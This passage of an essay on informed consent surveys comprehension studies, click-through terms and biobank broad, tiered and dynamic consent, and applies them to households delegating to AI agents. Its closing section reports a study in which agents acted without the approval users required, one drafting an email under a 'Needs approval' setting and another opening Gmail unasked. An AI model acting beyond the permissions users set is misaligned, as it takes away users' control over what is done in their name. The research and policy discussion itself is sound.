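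Scores did improve when people who got a question wrong reread the relevant part of the form and answered another question on the same topic. The improvement was significant for both forms and at every level of education, although the least educated group still struggled. Some of it may have come from luck, because a guess on a true-or-false question has an even chance of being right. Even after the second try, about a third of people fell short of a perfect score, the result that had made the panel of consent experts waver.

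Trials with real patients also give little support to shortening consent forms without other changes. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) tested more than 4,000 people joining START, a large HIV treatment trial. Each site used either a standard or a concise form, chosen at random. With the standard form, 82.0% of participants understood randomization, compared with 80.2% with the concise one, and the median score was 13 out of 16 in both groups. In both groups, far more people understood randomization than the 52% in the meta-analysis, perhaps because staff explained it well or because the question was easy.

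How a consent form is written may matter more than how long it is. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine being patients deciding whether to join a stroke-prevention study. Each person read one of three forms. The long form had 21 pages and came from a real trial by the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The medium form had 14 pages, with simpler words, shorter sentences, tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits. The short form had three pages and followed a template from the American drug regulator.

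Readers of the medium form answered 79.3% of the questions correctly, against 65.7% for the long form and 69.3% for the short one. The difference between the long and short forms was not statistically significant. Among medium-form readers, 68.2% correctly identified the drug's most common risk, compared with 31.1% of long-form readers. The short form was as easy to read as the medium one, so simple language alone probably does not explain the medium form's advantage. The medium form may have cut clutter while keeping enough detail for people to make sense of the study.

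It is less clear that this would work in a clinic, where people are tired or worried about their health. After the first round, Kasperbauer and colleagues added six short statements to the end of their form, mostly about points patients had misunderstood. They then tested 144 new patients, who again answered 53% of the questions correctly. Scores did not improve significantly on any individual question, including those the new statements addressed directly.

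People also judge their own understanding poorly. Among those who read Emanuel and colleagues' long form, 93.2% felt well or very well informed, but fewer than a third could identify the most common risk. A provider that has users tick "I have read and understood the terms" therefore learns very little about what they understand.

### Clicking "I agree" online

Someone who signs up for an online service often has only a link and a button, while a patient who joins a trial usually has a form, some time and a member of staff to ask. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. People could accept its privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone then saw the terms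 of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

NameDrop's terms allowed it to pass users' data to their employers and to the National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Even so, 93% of participants accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

No court would enforce the clause about the child, so missing it does a user no harm. But a real company could act on the clause about employers, and many people would want to refuse it. The experiment mainly measured whether people read the terms, whereas the medical quizzes measure what people take from a form after they have had a chance to read it. Better wording cannot help someone who never opens the document. A summary at the top might, but Emanuel and colleagues note that people who get a short summary with a standard consent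 form routinely ignore the full form. Users are then likely to miss anything the provider leaves out of the summary.

In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) see such problems as part of a wider "crisis of consent" in American law, a loss of faith that consent can serve its legal purposes. They argue that the digital economy has widened the information gap between companies and consumers and cast doubt on whether consumers' choices are coherent.

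A household that signs up for an AI agent is more like NameDrop's users than like a trial participant, and it has more at stake than those users did. The biobank results suggest that it will understand what it can see the agent do and miss what happens out of view. Donors tend to understand that they are giving blood but misunderstand who will use it later. Similarly, the household can see that the agent compares insurance policies, but it is less likely to know who else receives its bank statements, whether the provider earns commission, or that a different model will be making the choices next month.

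Beskow and colleagues' procedure would be easy to adapt to an app. Before activating the agent, the provider could ask the user whether the agent can sign a contract without approval, how much it can spend, and how to stop it. A user who got an answer wrong would see the relevant sentence and get another question. This would take a minute or two and would teach the user more than a link to forty pages of terms. Providers have a commercial reason not to do this, since each extra question gives the user another chance to give up.

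### What the quizzes measure

A low score does not always mean that someone failed to understand. Emanuel and colleagues did not let people look back at the form, and they accept that such a quiz may test recall as well as comprehension. Tam and colleagues found that the longer researchers waited to test people, the less likely those people were to name a risk or understand confidentiality. Kasperbauer and colleagues tested patients several days after they joined, and the patients may have known more on the day itself. Testing immediately can raise scores, since people can repeat what they have just heard. The Ugandan researchers suspected that this had happened in their study.

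After a longer delay, some people forget that they consented. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes an American study in which 25% of participants did not remember signing a consent form for genomic research. In a Swedish biobank, only 64.5% of participants knew they had agreed to donate blood, and 31.6% knew they could withdraw.

Forgetting does not invalidate the original consent. A patient who understood an operation on Monday and has forgotten the details by Friday still consented to it. But a biobank keeps using a donated sample for years, and an AI agent keeps acting, so the right to withdraw protects only people who remember giving permission. A household's understanding of its agent six months after signing up therefore matters nearly as much as its understanding at the start.

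By Keren and Lev's reasoning, a wrong answer is more worrying than "I don't know", because a donor who is sure that the biobank doesn't share data has no reason to ask. Kasperbauer and colleagues counted both as failures to understand, which is reasonable for a test of knowledge. In their study, 25% of answers were wrong and 22% were "I don't know".

A quiz can also mark a sensible answer as wrong. *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish‐Language Consent Materials for Biobanks* describes interviews in which several people said that taking part in a biobank could benefit their health, which the quiz counted as an error. They explained that the biobank might tell them if it found a serious and treatable condition. They had understood the form but disagreed about what counts as a benefit.

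Quizzes test what the form says, which may not be what matters to the person signing. Eisenhauer and colleagues found only one study that told donors about moral risks and tested whether they had understood them. One such risk is that researchers will use a donor's sample for work the donor considers wrong. A donor could answer every question about storage and confidentiality correctly and still not know a fact that would have made them refuse.

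The questionnaires used to test understanding are often weak. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found only three tools with strong evidence that they measure understanding accurately and consistently. The most widely used questionnaire was not one of them. Researchers also seldom involved patients in designing the questions, which may help explain why some questionnaires miss what patients care about.

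Many studies also test only people who agreed to take part. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* found that men who had declined to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer rated their own understanding lower than participants did on every item. Beskow and colleagues similarly found that people with higher quiz scores were more willing to donate to a biobank. Perhaps people decline what they don't understand, which would be reasonable. If so, studies of participants alone overstate how much everyone invited understands.

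### Invalid consent or a lower standard

Even allowing for these faults, people do not usually understand everything they agree to. If valid consent required a correct answer to every question that experts consider essential, none of the 258 patients in Kasperbauer and colleagues' two rounds would have shown that they had given it. By that standard, a great deal of medical research and nearly every online service operate without valid consent.

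Dougherty's standard is easier to meet, but some trial participants probably fell short of it too. About a third did not understand the risks, and more than a third did not know that other treatment would be available if they withdrew. Some of them may still have known enough, since Dougherty asks only for a rough idea of the major dangers, not a list.

Even the minimal view, which requires participants to know what they are agreeing to and that they can refuse, excludes many people. About a quarter did not know that they were taking part in research, and about a quarter did not know that it was voluntary. These may be different people, in which case fewer than 75% met both conditions. But the minimal view asks participants to understand only a few simple facts, so researchers can realistically check whether they do and explain the facts again if they don't.

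Some experts would rather lower the standard for understanding than turn people away. In *Exploring understanding of "understanding"*, Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) interviewed about half the members of their panel after it had retreated from its own list of facts essential for biobank donors to understand. More than three-quarters thought donors should have to understand some minimum. But about half would still enrol people who fell short, including about a third of those who wanted a minimum. "We all kinda backed down," one of them said. Many argued that biobanks pose little risk and that ethics committees and other safeguards protect donors. Others appealed to autonomy, arguing that adults may decide for themselves how much they want to know.

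Beskow and Weinfurt suggest that understanding may be better seen as an aspiration than as a requirement. This fits how the experts reasoned, but it would be a poor rule for every fact. A donor who does not know that the biobank will keep her blood has not agreed to that, and no committee can change this. But she can agree to donate without understanding how the biobank encrypts her data, and others can check the encryption for her. The experts were right to drop some items from their list if those items were like the encryption example, but the number of people who failed a question is not in itself a reason to drop it.

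The experts' point about low risk does not apply to an AI agent with access to a family's savings. When Beskow and Weinfurt asked the experts about a late-stage trial of a new cancer drug, all thought understanding mattered more there than in a biobank, although few changed their minds about whether to exclude people. If a user still believes after a second explanation that the agent only makes suggestions, the provider should not give the agent the power to sign.

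## Broad consent as agreement to a system of governance

Many of the experts who would enrol biobank donors with a poor grasp of the details relied on ethics committees to protect those donors. Broad consent makes this reliance part of the agreement, because someone other than the donor decides whether each new study falls within its limits. If people can validly consent in this way to research that nobody has designed yet, a household might also be able to consent to an AI agent's future decisions.

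### How UK Biobank does it

UK Biobank began recruiting in 2006 and enrolled 500,000 people aged 40 to 69. UK Biobank's *Consent* (2011), a manual for staff, describes how they gave consent. Volunteers received an information leaflet with their invitation. At the assessment centre, a member of staff invited questions and took each of them to a touch-screen computer, where two screens summarised the leaflet. Volunteers then touched "I agree" beside seven statements and signed on an electronic pad. They had to finish these steps before the blood test or any other measurement.

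Donors agreed that UK Biobank could obtain their medical and other health records, store their blood and urine for the long term, and use all of this for "health-related research purposes", even after they died or lost mental capacity. They gave up all rights to the samples. They accepted that they would receive almost none of their results and earn nothing if the research led to a new treatment. They could leave at any time without giving a reason. None of the seven statements they agreed to mentions a particular disease, study or researcher.

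The limits on later research come mostly from UK Biobank's promises to its donors, which its *Access Procedures* (2022) summarises. UK Biobank promised to keep every use consistent with its stated aims, protect donors' anonymity, ensure that each project has scientific and ethics approval, and publish information about how researchers use the collection.

A researcher who wants the data must apply, pay a fee and sign a legal agreement that forbids any attempt to identify donors. UK Biobank checks whether the applicant is a genuine researcher and whether the project is health-related, in the public interest and consistent with the donors' consent. Drug companies and universities face the same test. A project needs a definable scope, though not a hypothesis: "An application to study anything about everything will not be successful." According to UK Biobank's *Access to the resource*, the principal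 investigator or a deputy recommends a decision and the Access Committee confirms it. Contentious applications typically go to that committee or to the board.

Most UK Biobank projects are not reviewed individually by an outside ethics committee. UK Biobank's *Ethics* explains that a regional research ethics committee approved the biobank as a whole in 2011 and renewed its approval in 2016 and 2021. Researchers can work under that approval, although they need separate clearance to contact donors again. In practice, UK Biobank usually decides whether a study falls within the consent. Our Future Health, another British health research programme, gives donors a part in this decision. Its *The Access Board* lists members of the public and participants among those who approve studies.

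UK Biobank keeps its donors informed through newsletters and meetings and publishes summaries of the projects it approves. A donor who dislikes what she reads can withdraw.

A study of which donors are likely to repay their loans would fall outside the consent because it has nothing to do with health. A study of whether genes affect how long people stay in school is harder to classify, since education and health are connected. UK Biobank deliberately leaves such cases open because it considers it unwise to predict decades of requests. It relies on published precedents and revises its procedures as it gains experience. Donors have therefore agreed to let a committee interpret the limits as well as apply them.

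### Consent to governance

Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord state the theory behind this arrangement in the title of an editorial, *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance* (2015). The donor consents to a known way of choosing studies, not to the thousands of unknown studies themselves. *The Biobank Consent Debate against meta consent* explains that this is possible because people can consent to whole sets of actions, provided that somebody at least partly independent monitors those actions.

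The ethicist Mark Sheehan compares broad consent to asking a friend to order for you in a restaurant. Not knowing which dish will arrive doesn't invalidate your permission. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) develop the comparison in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, arguing that someone who delegates a choice needs different information from someone who makes it. The person delegating should want to know how the other person will choose, which values will guide the choice and what it is meant to achieve. Sheehan and colleagues think critics of broad consent wrongly assume that only specific consent, which covers one described study or act, can be valid.

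If Sheehan and colleagues are right, a biobank donor does not need a list of future studies but does need to know something about the people who will choose them. Donors could in principle learn this, but biobanks still have to teach it. Donors do badly on quiz questions about who will use their data, and UK Biobank's seven statements do not mention the access committee.

The Swedish ethicists Mats Hansson and Gert Helgesson also defend broad consent, partly on practical grounds. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris et al., 2019) credits them, among others, with discussing the burden of asking donors again before each study. That burden is especially heavy for biobanks that study dementia or work with dying patients, whose donors may be unable to answer a second request. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022) connects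 Hansson's work with the question of whether consent rules serve people who want to take part in research. A rule that allowed only specific consent would stop a willing donor from helping with studies that nobody has planned yet.

### What broad consent can hide

Bjørn Hofmann (2009) thinks the case for broad consent fails. In *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, he rejects four common arguments for it: the benefits are high, the risks are low, it respects autonomy and it fits current practice. Defenders usually add that biobanks must handle information safely, let people withdraw and get an ethics board's approval for expanded research. In Hofmann's view, these conditions are either so strict that no research could meet them or too weak to address important problems. Broad consent can then hide those problems and damage trust in research. He does not conclude that biobanks should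 close or that people cannot authorise future research on their samples.

A biobank's ethics board could approve almost nothing if each study had to be acceptable to all of its half a million donors. But if the board checked only privacy and scientific quality, a pacifist's donation might be used in research on how to keep soldiers awake. She would probably never find out, and the biobank could cite her signed consent form as permission.

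Defenders of broad consent can drop some of the four arguments without weakening their case much. Current practice may be wrong. The benefits of research are a reason to do it, but they do not show that donors agreed to it. Sheehan (2011), in *Broad consent is informed consent*, considers the argument from low risk unproductive, because people who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about how much it matters. For example, some care much more than others about controlling their personal information. His own defence rests on delegation, which people use for serious decisions as well as everyday ones like what to have for dinner.

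Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that donors can be well enough informed. Once a nurse has drawn the blood, the main risk to the donor is a leak of personal information. The likelihood of a leak depends mostly on how the biobank stores and shares data, and much less on what any one study investigates. A consent form that describes the biobank's security and governance could therefore cover the main risk, which a form about a single study would leave out.

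This answers only part of Hofmann's objection. Wiertz and Boldt accept the point about leaks but reply that self-determination includes deciding which research to support, as well as avoiding harm. The pacifist has grounds to object to the military study even if her data stay safe.

Hofmann's fear that broad consent hides things also fits some biobank forms. In *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science*, Kaaya (2025) examined what biobanks tell prospective donors in Europe. Most of the information was consistent with the law, but some of it could still mislead donors about who may use their data and what happens if they withdraw. A few statements were plainly wrong. Kaaya still thinks broad consent can be valid. She rejects Faden and Beauchamp's demand for substantial understanding, which nobody can have of unknown research, and follows Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, who ask whether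 the procedure was fair to both sides. A fair procedure requires accurate and accessible information, so a misleading form would fail this test too, but a biobank could correct the form without having to describe studies that do not yet exist.

### Making broad consent deeper

Mikkelsen and colleagues concede that ordinary broad consent protects donors' values poorly, and that the protection weakens over time. Donors may change their minds about what matters, or never hear about new kinds of research. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025) gives the example of a healthy 25-year-old who lets researchers see all her future health records. Years later those records may mention mental illness or domestic violence. She might now refuse, but nobody asks her, and she has probably forgotten that she agreed.

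Mikkelsen and colleagues propose "deep" broad consent. The biobank states the core values that will guide its decisions and the research it will not allow. Before each study, reviewers must decide whether it falls within the consent, separately from whether it is ethical or scientifically sound in other respects. They must pay attention to minority views, since a study that most donors welcome may still offend some of them. The biobank must also write to all donors regularly, perhaps once a year, about recent results, newly approved studies and its plans. The consent form states that the consent is valid only if the biobank keeps donors informed in this way.

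This last requirement is the most useful part of the proposal. UK Biobank already checks that projects fit the consent donors gave and sends newsletters, but its consent form does not make consent conditional on either. Under deep broad consent, a biobank that stopped writing to its donors would lose permission to use their samples. Donors could still ignore the letters.

Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that the model's firm limits will exclude some valuable studies that donors would have accepted if asked. They also admit that reviewers will misjudge some borderline cases, so some donors will still contribute to research they oppose.

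The model also leaves open what happens when the governance changes. UK Biobank's *Further information leaflet* told volunteers that an independent Ethics and Governance Council would monitor the project. In 2018 UK Biobank replaced the council with an advisory committee of its own board, as the council had recommended. If donors consented to governance, this changed what they had consented to, and it arguably mattered more than any single study. Sheehan and colleagues suggest that a biobank may need to ask for consent again when it changes its policies or its approach to data access. A donor who joined because of the independent oversight would have good reason to expect such a request when that oversight ends.

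### Blanket consent

Someone who gives blanket consent gives permission once for any future research use. Thompson and McNamee (2017), in *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, consider it the weakest form of consent for protecting individuals. It may be voluntary, but it is not informed, and the right to withdraw helps only people who know what research they would be withdrawing from.

Nielsen and Kongsholm (2022), in *Blanket Consent and Trust in the Biobanking Context*, defend blanket consent but argue that a biobank may ask for it only if robust institutional oversight protects donors against misuse. If those safeguards exist and are likely to last, a donor's consent can make the arrangement legitimate. Nielsen and Kongsholm do not think that more opportunities for misuse make consent more dubious. If Amy lets Ben borrow her shovel whenever she isn't using it, he has many more chances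 to misuse it than if she lent it to him for one afternoon, but her consent seems just as good.

The example works partly because shovels are familiar. Amy knows roughly the worst that Ben could do with hers, and what a shovel can do will not change next month. A donor does not know this about her genetic data, because researchers will analyze it with methods that do not exist yet. The argument therefore depends mostly on the condition about oversight.

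Blanket consent is also closer to broad consent than the names suggest. Nielsen and Kongsholm use "broad" for consent to a fairly narrow field, such as research on one type of disease. By that definition, UK Biobank's permission for all health-related research is nearly blanket. Wiertz and Boldt likewise find no agreed line between broad consent and consent without restrictions. When consent covers such a wide range of research, donors depend more on who enforces the form than on its wording.

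### Entrusting a sample

UK Biobank's donors give up their rights to their samples, as people do when they make a gift. Tindana, Molyneux and colleagues (2017) propose a different view of donation in *It is an entrustment*, based on research in Navrongo, Ghana, and Kilifi, Kenya. They found an unspoken understanding that people who gave blood also gave researchers the responsibility to use it wisely. Researchers entrusted with a sample therefore take on duties that the recipient of a gift does not have.

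Tindana and colleagues set out what these duties involve. Researchers should still obtain specific consent for studies they have already planned. For later uses, the research institution must periodically account for the samples, consult the community about what is acceptable, and give something back, for example by strengthening local health services. If it sends samples abroad, the foreign researchers also take on duties and must report back on how they use the samples. A board of trustees or a community advisory board would represent the people who gave the samples.

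Broad consent is acceptable on this account only if there are genuine attempts to build trustworthy institutions that have earned the trust of the communities they work in, and a signed consent form cannot substitute for such institutions. Tindana and colleagues also note that ethics committees often depend on research institutions for money and training, which can make it hard for the committees to refuse a study the institution wants. They would prefer governments to fund the committees directly.

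Entrustment describes an AI agent's position better than gift-giving does. A family that connects its savings account to an agent still owns the savings and expects the provider to look after them for the family's benefit.

### Broad consent in law

American and European law both allow broad consent, with different limits. In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally supported research on people. Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent* that researchers who wanted to reuse samples once had to either get consent for the specific study or ask an ethics board to waive consent. Since January 2019, they have also been able to ask for broad consent to store and reuse identifiable samples and data. According to *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent*, an ethics board may then need to check only whether a later study falls within that consent. If someone has refused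 broad consent, the board cannot waive consent for that person's identifiable material.

American donors have less protection than this suggests. Rothstein and colleagues point out that broad consent may last indefinitely, and that researchers can use samples without telling anyone once they remove the identifying details. Some researchers therefore have little reason to ask for broad consent.

European Union data protection law requires consent to be specific. Rothstein and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Board accepts broad consent for projects within a stated scope and with additional safeguards, but not blanket consent to unspecified research of any kind. Wiertz and Boldt note that scholars disagree about whether the broad consent that biobanks traditionally use is specific enough. Researchers can also rely on other legal grounds, such as the public interest. UK Biobank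 calls consent the "cornerstone" of its activities but does not use it as its main legal basis for handling data. A new EU regulation on health data limits researchers' permits to ten years, with a possible extension of ten more.

### A mandate for the household's agent

A household could give its AI agent a mandate on the same model. Its purpose might be to keep the house and car insured for at least their present cover, and to keep the family's savings in accounts that a government scheme protects. The mandate would also forbid the agent to borrow money, touch a pension, cancel a policy before its replacement has started, or favour products that earn the provider a commission.

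A reviewer independent of the provider would check each new version of the agent, and each new power it was given, before the agent could act on them under existing mandates. Even if a new version were better in other ways, the reviewer would have to ask, as in deep broad consent, whether it still did what users agreed to. The reviewer could check this without understanding how the model computes, for example by giving it a few thousand test cases and counting how often it drops flood cover to save money. Users would receive regular notice of what the agent had done and what had changed. If the notices stopped, the agent's authority would lapse.

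With such a mandate, the user would need to know only that someone will compare any future model with the promises the user received, not what that model will be like.

### Where the comparison weakens

An agent can do its user far more harm than a biobank usually does its donors. Donors' data can leak. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) records the British government's announcement in April 2026 that someone had advertised UK Biobank data for sale online. But an agent can leave a family uninsured when a fire happens. A defence of broad consent that relies on low risk therefore does not extend to agents. Sheehan's defence still applies, since people also delegate high-stakes decisions to lawyers and trustees. But because the stakes are higher, the user must know more about the major risks and the reviewer must test more thoroughly.

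AI agents also need stronger oversight because they act quickly. An access committee can examine a research project before it starts, but an agent may sign a contract before anyone has looked at it, and some of its mistakes will be irreversible. A reviewer can approve a version of the agent without seeing the individual decisions it will make. Other controls would have to cover those decisions, such as a two-day delay before any large transfer and a spending cap that the bank enforces even if the agent ignores it.

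The provider's commercial motives raise a similar problem. UK Biobank charges researchers enough to cover its costs, whereas an agent's provider might earn more when the agent chooses a worse policy. People delegate to lawyers and brokers, who also work for money but have duties to their clients and can lose their licences. A provider would need comparable duties and a reviewer it could not dismiss. Without them, a user who accepts open-ended terms gives blanket consent with no oversight, which Nielsen and Kongsholm would not allow a biobank even to ask for.

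Other differences weaken the analogy itself. Sheehan and colleagues argue that researchers, not donors, should decide which choices to offer, because research needs expertise and aims to benefit future patients. They compare donors to airline passengers, who can decide whether to fly but cannot redirect the plane, and to overseas volunteers, whose projects would suffer if they kept changing their plans. They contrast both with sandwich-shop customers, who may combine fillings however they like because they are the authority on their own lunch.

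A household buying insurance is much more like the customer in the sandwich shop. It is the authority on how much risk it wants to bear, and no future patient suffers if it changes its mind. The practical case for broad consent is also weaker, because a biobank would have to contact half a million people before every study, while an agent can ask one family about one contract in a single message. When a decision is rare, expensive and easy to explain, such as moving most of the family's savings, the provider has no good reason to rely on a broad mandate instead of asking. Broad consent makes more sense for small, frequent decisions and for model updates, which most users could not assess.

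The most serious difference is who chooses. In the restaurant, the dish is chosen by a friend whose taste you know something about. In a biobank, a committee of people chooses the studies by a published test and can give reasons. Donors cannot foresee the research, but they can find out how the committee will decide. In the household's case, the agent chooses the policy, and nobody can fully explain how. The user therefore lacks some of the information that Sheehan and colleagues think a person should want before delegating a choice.

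Consent to governance can still apply to the limits of the mandate, the approval of updates and the response to mistakes, which the reviewer and the provider control. It does not extend to the agent's own judgement within those limits, which the user can assess only from test results and a record of past decisions. This matters little if the mandate is "find the same insurance cover for less", because the limits settle almost everything, but it matters much more if the mandate is "invest our savings sensibly" and the agent has to make nearly all the decisions itself.

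## Tiered and dynamic consent

A household that finds a broad mandate too permissive could let an AI agent make some kinds of decisions but not others, or keep the power to revise its choices as the agent changes. Biobanks have tried both approaches. In tiered consent, donors accept or refuse listed categories of research. In dynamic consent, they use a website or app to manage their choices over time and see what researchers are doing.

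### Choosing from a list

Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian research project, tested couples for genetic variants that could give their children a severe inherited condition. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants could also set limits on later research. An optional page had ten questions, each with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". Four were about whether non-profit organisations, universities, governments or companies could use the samples and data. Three were about the purpose, such as health research or research on ancestry. The others were about sharing health records and survey answers without genetic data, and whether the participant wanted to hear about each use.

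Of the 4,288 people who answered, 78.2% would let universities use their data, but only 33.7% would let companies use it. Fewer than a third said yes to all seven questions about users and purposes. UK Biobank's donors cannot let universities use their data while refusing companies.

Researchers draw up the categories that donors choose from. The Australian list grew out of a consent platform that follows the Data Use Ontology, a standard set of terms for permitted uses of genetic data. Standard terms help other institutions interpret a donor's choices, but they leave out any use that their writers did not think of. The Australian page has no box for military research, so a pacifist who accepted health research would probably also be consenting to a study of how to keep soldiers awake.

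The categories can also become outdated. In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) accept an argument by Mikkelsen and colleagues that a donor's choices may become less precise over time, because nobody can anticipate all the directions research will take. When a study fits no category, the biobank can treat it as refused, contact the donor, or fall back on broad consent. Mackenzie's Mission used broad consent for participants who left the optional questions unanswered, so a blank answer did not count as a refusal. A biobank can reasonably choose any of these rules, provided donors know which one it follows.

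### Choices that change over time

Jane Kaye and colleagues described dynamic consent in a 2015 paper. Biobank donors log in to a platform to see what they have agreed to, read about current research and change their answers. The biobank can use the same platform to ask for consent to a particular study. Each donor's choices stay linked to their samples and data, so a researcher who receives the data also receives the limits on its use.

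The longest-running example is CHRIS, a health study in a rural valley in northern Italy. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, explain that Italian privacy law required consent to be specific and to be renewed for new studies, and that the researchers thought it too expensive to contact everyone again by ordinary means. The study enrolled 13,393 adults between 2011 and 2018. Participants received a brochure at home, watched a nine-minute film at the study centre, then made their choices on a screen with an assistant nearby.

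To join, participants must agree to the medical tests, the storage of samples and the drawing of family trees. They can decide whether CHRIS may share their data with research partners or through public databases, whether it may contact them again, and which results they want to hear about. They can also choose whether it should keep, anonymise or destroy their data and samples if they die or lose capacity. They can change any of these choices later, online or by telephone. Someone who no longer wants outside researchers to have their data can therefore stay in the study, whereas a donor who had given only broad consent might have to leave.

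In 2016, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed a further refinement called meta-consent, in which donors choose how they want the biobank to ask for their consent. For example, a donor might give broad consent for university research on her health records, want a separate request for each genetic study, and refuse requests from companies. This lets each donor decide how involved to be. But donors have to choose before they know how many requests they will get, and someone who asks to decide case by case may regret it if there are many.

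### What people do with the choices

Mascalzoni and colleagues report that only 22 CHRIS participants, about one in 600, changed a consent choice between 2011 and 2018. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, though one came more than five years later. Almost everyone had initially agreed to share data, 99.7% with research partners and 98.6% through databases.

In the Australian project, many more participants never made a detailed choice. Only 23.5% of the 18,212 participants answered any of the optional questions. Most people enrolled through a portal where they had to open the page of questions from a dashboard, and 91.3% of the portal users who made no choices never opened it. Eighty-six people, most of whom had technical trouble with the portal, used a form that took them through every page, and 75 of them answered. So did all 132 people who enrolled with a staff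 member beside them. Haas and colleagues did not assign people to these groups at random, but the differences are so large that the position of the questions probably mattered more than people's interest in them.

Of the portal users who did make choices, 6.7% later changed at least one. About 61% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, presumably in the same session. Later changes tended to follow a message from the project. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people changed their answers, and 43 did so after an email warned them that the portal would soon close. Outside news had almost no effect. Nobody seems to have reacted to a large data breach at a telecommunications company, and in the week after news of another at a health insurer, one person changed five answers, making all of them more restrictive.

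These figures could mean that people are content with their choices, or that they have forgotten them. A 2014 survey of some CHRIS participants found that they valued being able to change their consent, although the researchers who reported this also run the study. In Australia, 57.5% of those who answered wanted to hear about every use of their data, which suggests that many people want to be informed even if they rarely intervene.

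Averages also obscure the views of the people who care most. Haas and colleagues looked separately at couples who had contacted the project with questions about data. Only 19 of these 44 people made detailed choices, but those 19 answered "Yes" 26.3% of the time, compared with 65.8% among everyone who answered. If a biobank dropped the detailed questions because few people used them, it would take that option away from the people with the strongest objections.

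There is less evidence that dynamic consent keeps people from dropping out. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey in which CHRIS participants said that regular communication motivated them to continue. But CHRIS has used dynamic consent from the start, so it has no comparison group, and a newsletter might have worked just as well.

### The burden of deciding

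Kristin Steinsbekk and colleagues argued in 2013 that dynamic consent would burden donors and waste researchers' time. Donors would receive frequent requests, many of them trivial. Some would feel they did not know enough to answer and would avoid research altogether. Frequent requests also shift responsibility onto the donor. If a study turns out to be objectionable, the biobank can point out that the donor approved it, even if she gave it little thought.

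Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that this misunderstands how dynamic consent works in practice. CHRIS participants agree to broad areas of research under fixed rules on access and oversight, and can choose how CHRIS contacts them. CHRIS does not ask them about every study. This is a good answer to the complaint about frequent requests, but CHRIS avoids them largely by relying on broad consent for most of its research and letting people adjust a few important settings.

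The burden is harder to avoid when many organisations ask for consent. A household might cope with three questions a month from its insurance agent but not with three from each of forty apps. Pistilli and Trevelin favour permissions that change as an AI system gains new abilities, and they want people to control how companies transform and combine their data. But they also say that nobody can manage countless consent decisions across thousands of services, and they call for organisations and policymakers to take more of the responsibility.

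### Using AI to explain the choices

Barnes and colleagues propose "demonstrated consent" to keep biobank donors informed without repeated consent requests. Donors start with broad consent, which they can narrow. The biobank gives each sample a unique digital token on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and updates it whenever researchers use the sample. Before releasing a sample, software checks the request against the donor's choices. Donors can ask questions of a language model, which looks up the study documents and explains them at the level the donor prefers. Barnes and colleagues also want the model to assess whether donors have understood.

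The proposal had no working prototype when it was published. The lead author founded and runs a company that sells blockchain products to biobanks, and two of his co-authors advise it. The idea could still be sound, but the claims that it would improve understanding and trust need testing.

Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, raise several problems. A language model that looks up documents is less likely to invent facts but still can, and nobody has said what error rate would be acceptable in a consent process. They also ask how a language model would judge comprehension, which dynamic consent usually tests with a short quiz. And if donors can see the blockchain only through the language model, they cannot check the record themselves, so an ordinary database might do as well.

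Holm, who helped devise meta-consent, co-wrote another critical reply, *Consent, Legal Certainty and the Need for Governance* (2025). It points out that a model that adapts its explanation to each donor will give each a slightly different one. Two donors who press the same button may then have agreed to different things, and a lawyer would have to read the whole conversation to know what a donor had consented to.

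A biobank could avoid some of these problems by having people write and check a few quiz questions and a short standard description of what the donor agrees to. The language model would help only donors who wanted more explanation or got an answer wrong. The same arrangement could help a household understand what its AI agent may do, although the provider's own chatbot might play down anything that would put customers off.

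A language model can answer a donor's questions about a study by drawing on the protocol that researchers wrote, and anybody can compare its answers with that protocol. It could not explain an agent's decisions in the same way. If a household asks why its agent preferred one insurer, the model can draw only on the agent's own account, which may be incomplete.

### Permission settings for agents

AI agents already offer something like tiered consent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers and developers. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". A household could use settings like these to let its agent read bank statements, make it ask before signing a contract, and stop it from borrowing money.

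The settings did not always work as their names suggested. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the technical record listed the action as needing no approval. Users could not turn off this automatic review without blocking the tool entirely. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, but its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Both products may have changed since. Still, a user who selects "Needs approval" has not agreed to let the software decide when approval is needed, so the provider cannot cite that setting as consent to actions the agent takes without asking.

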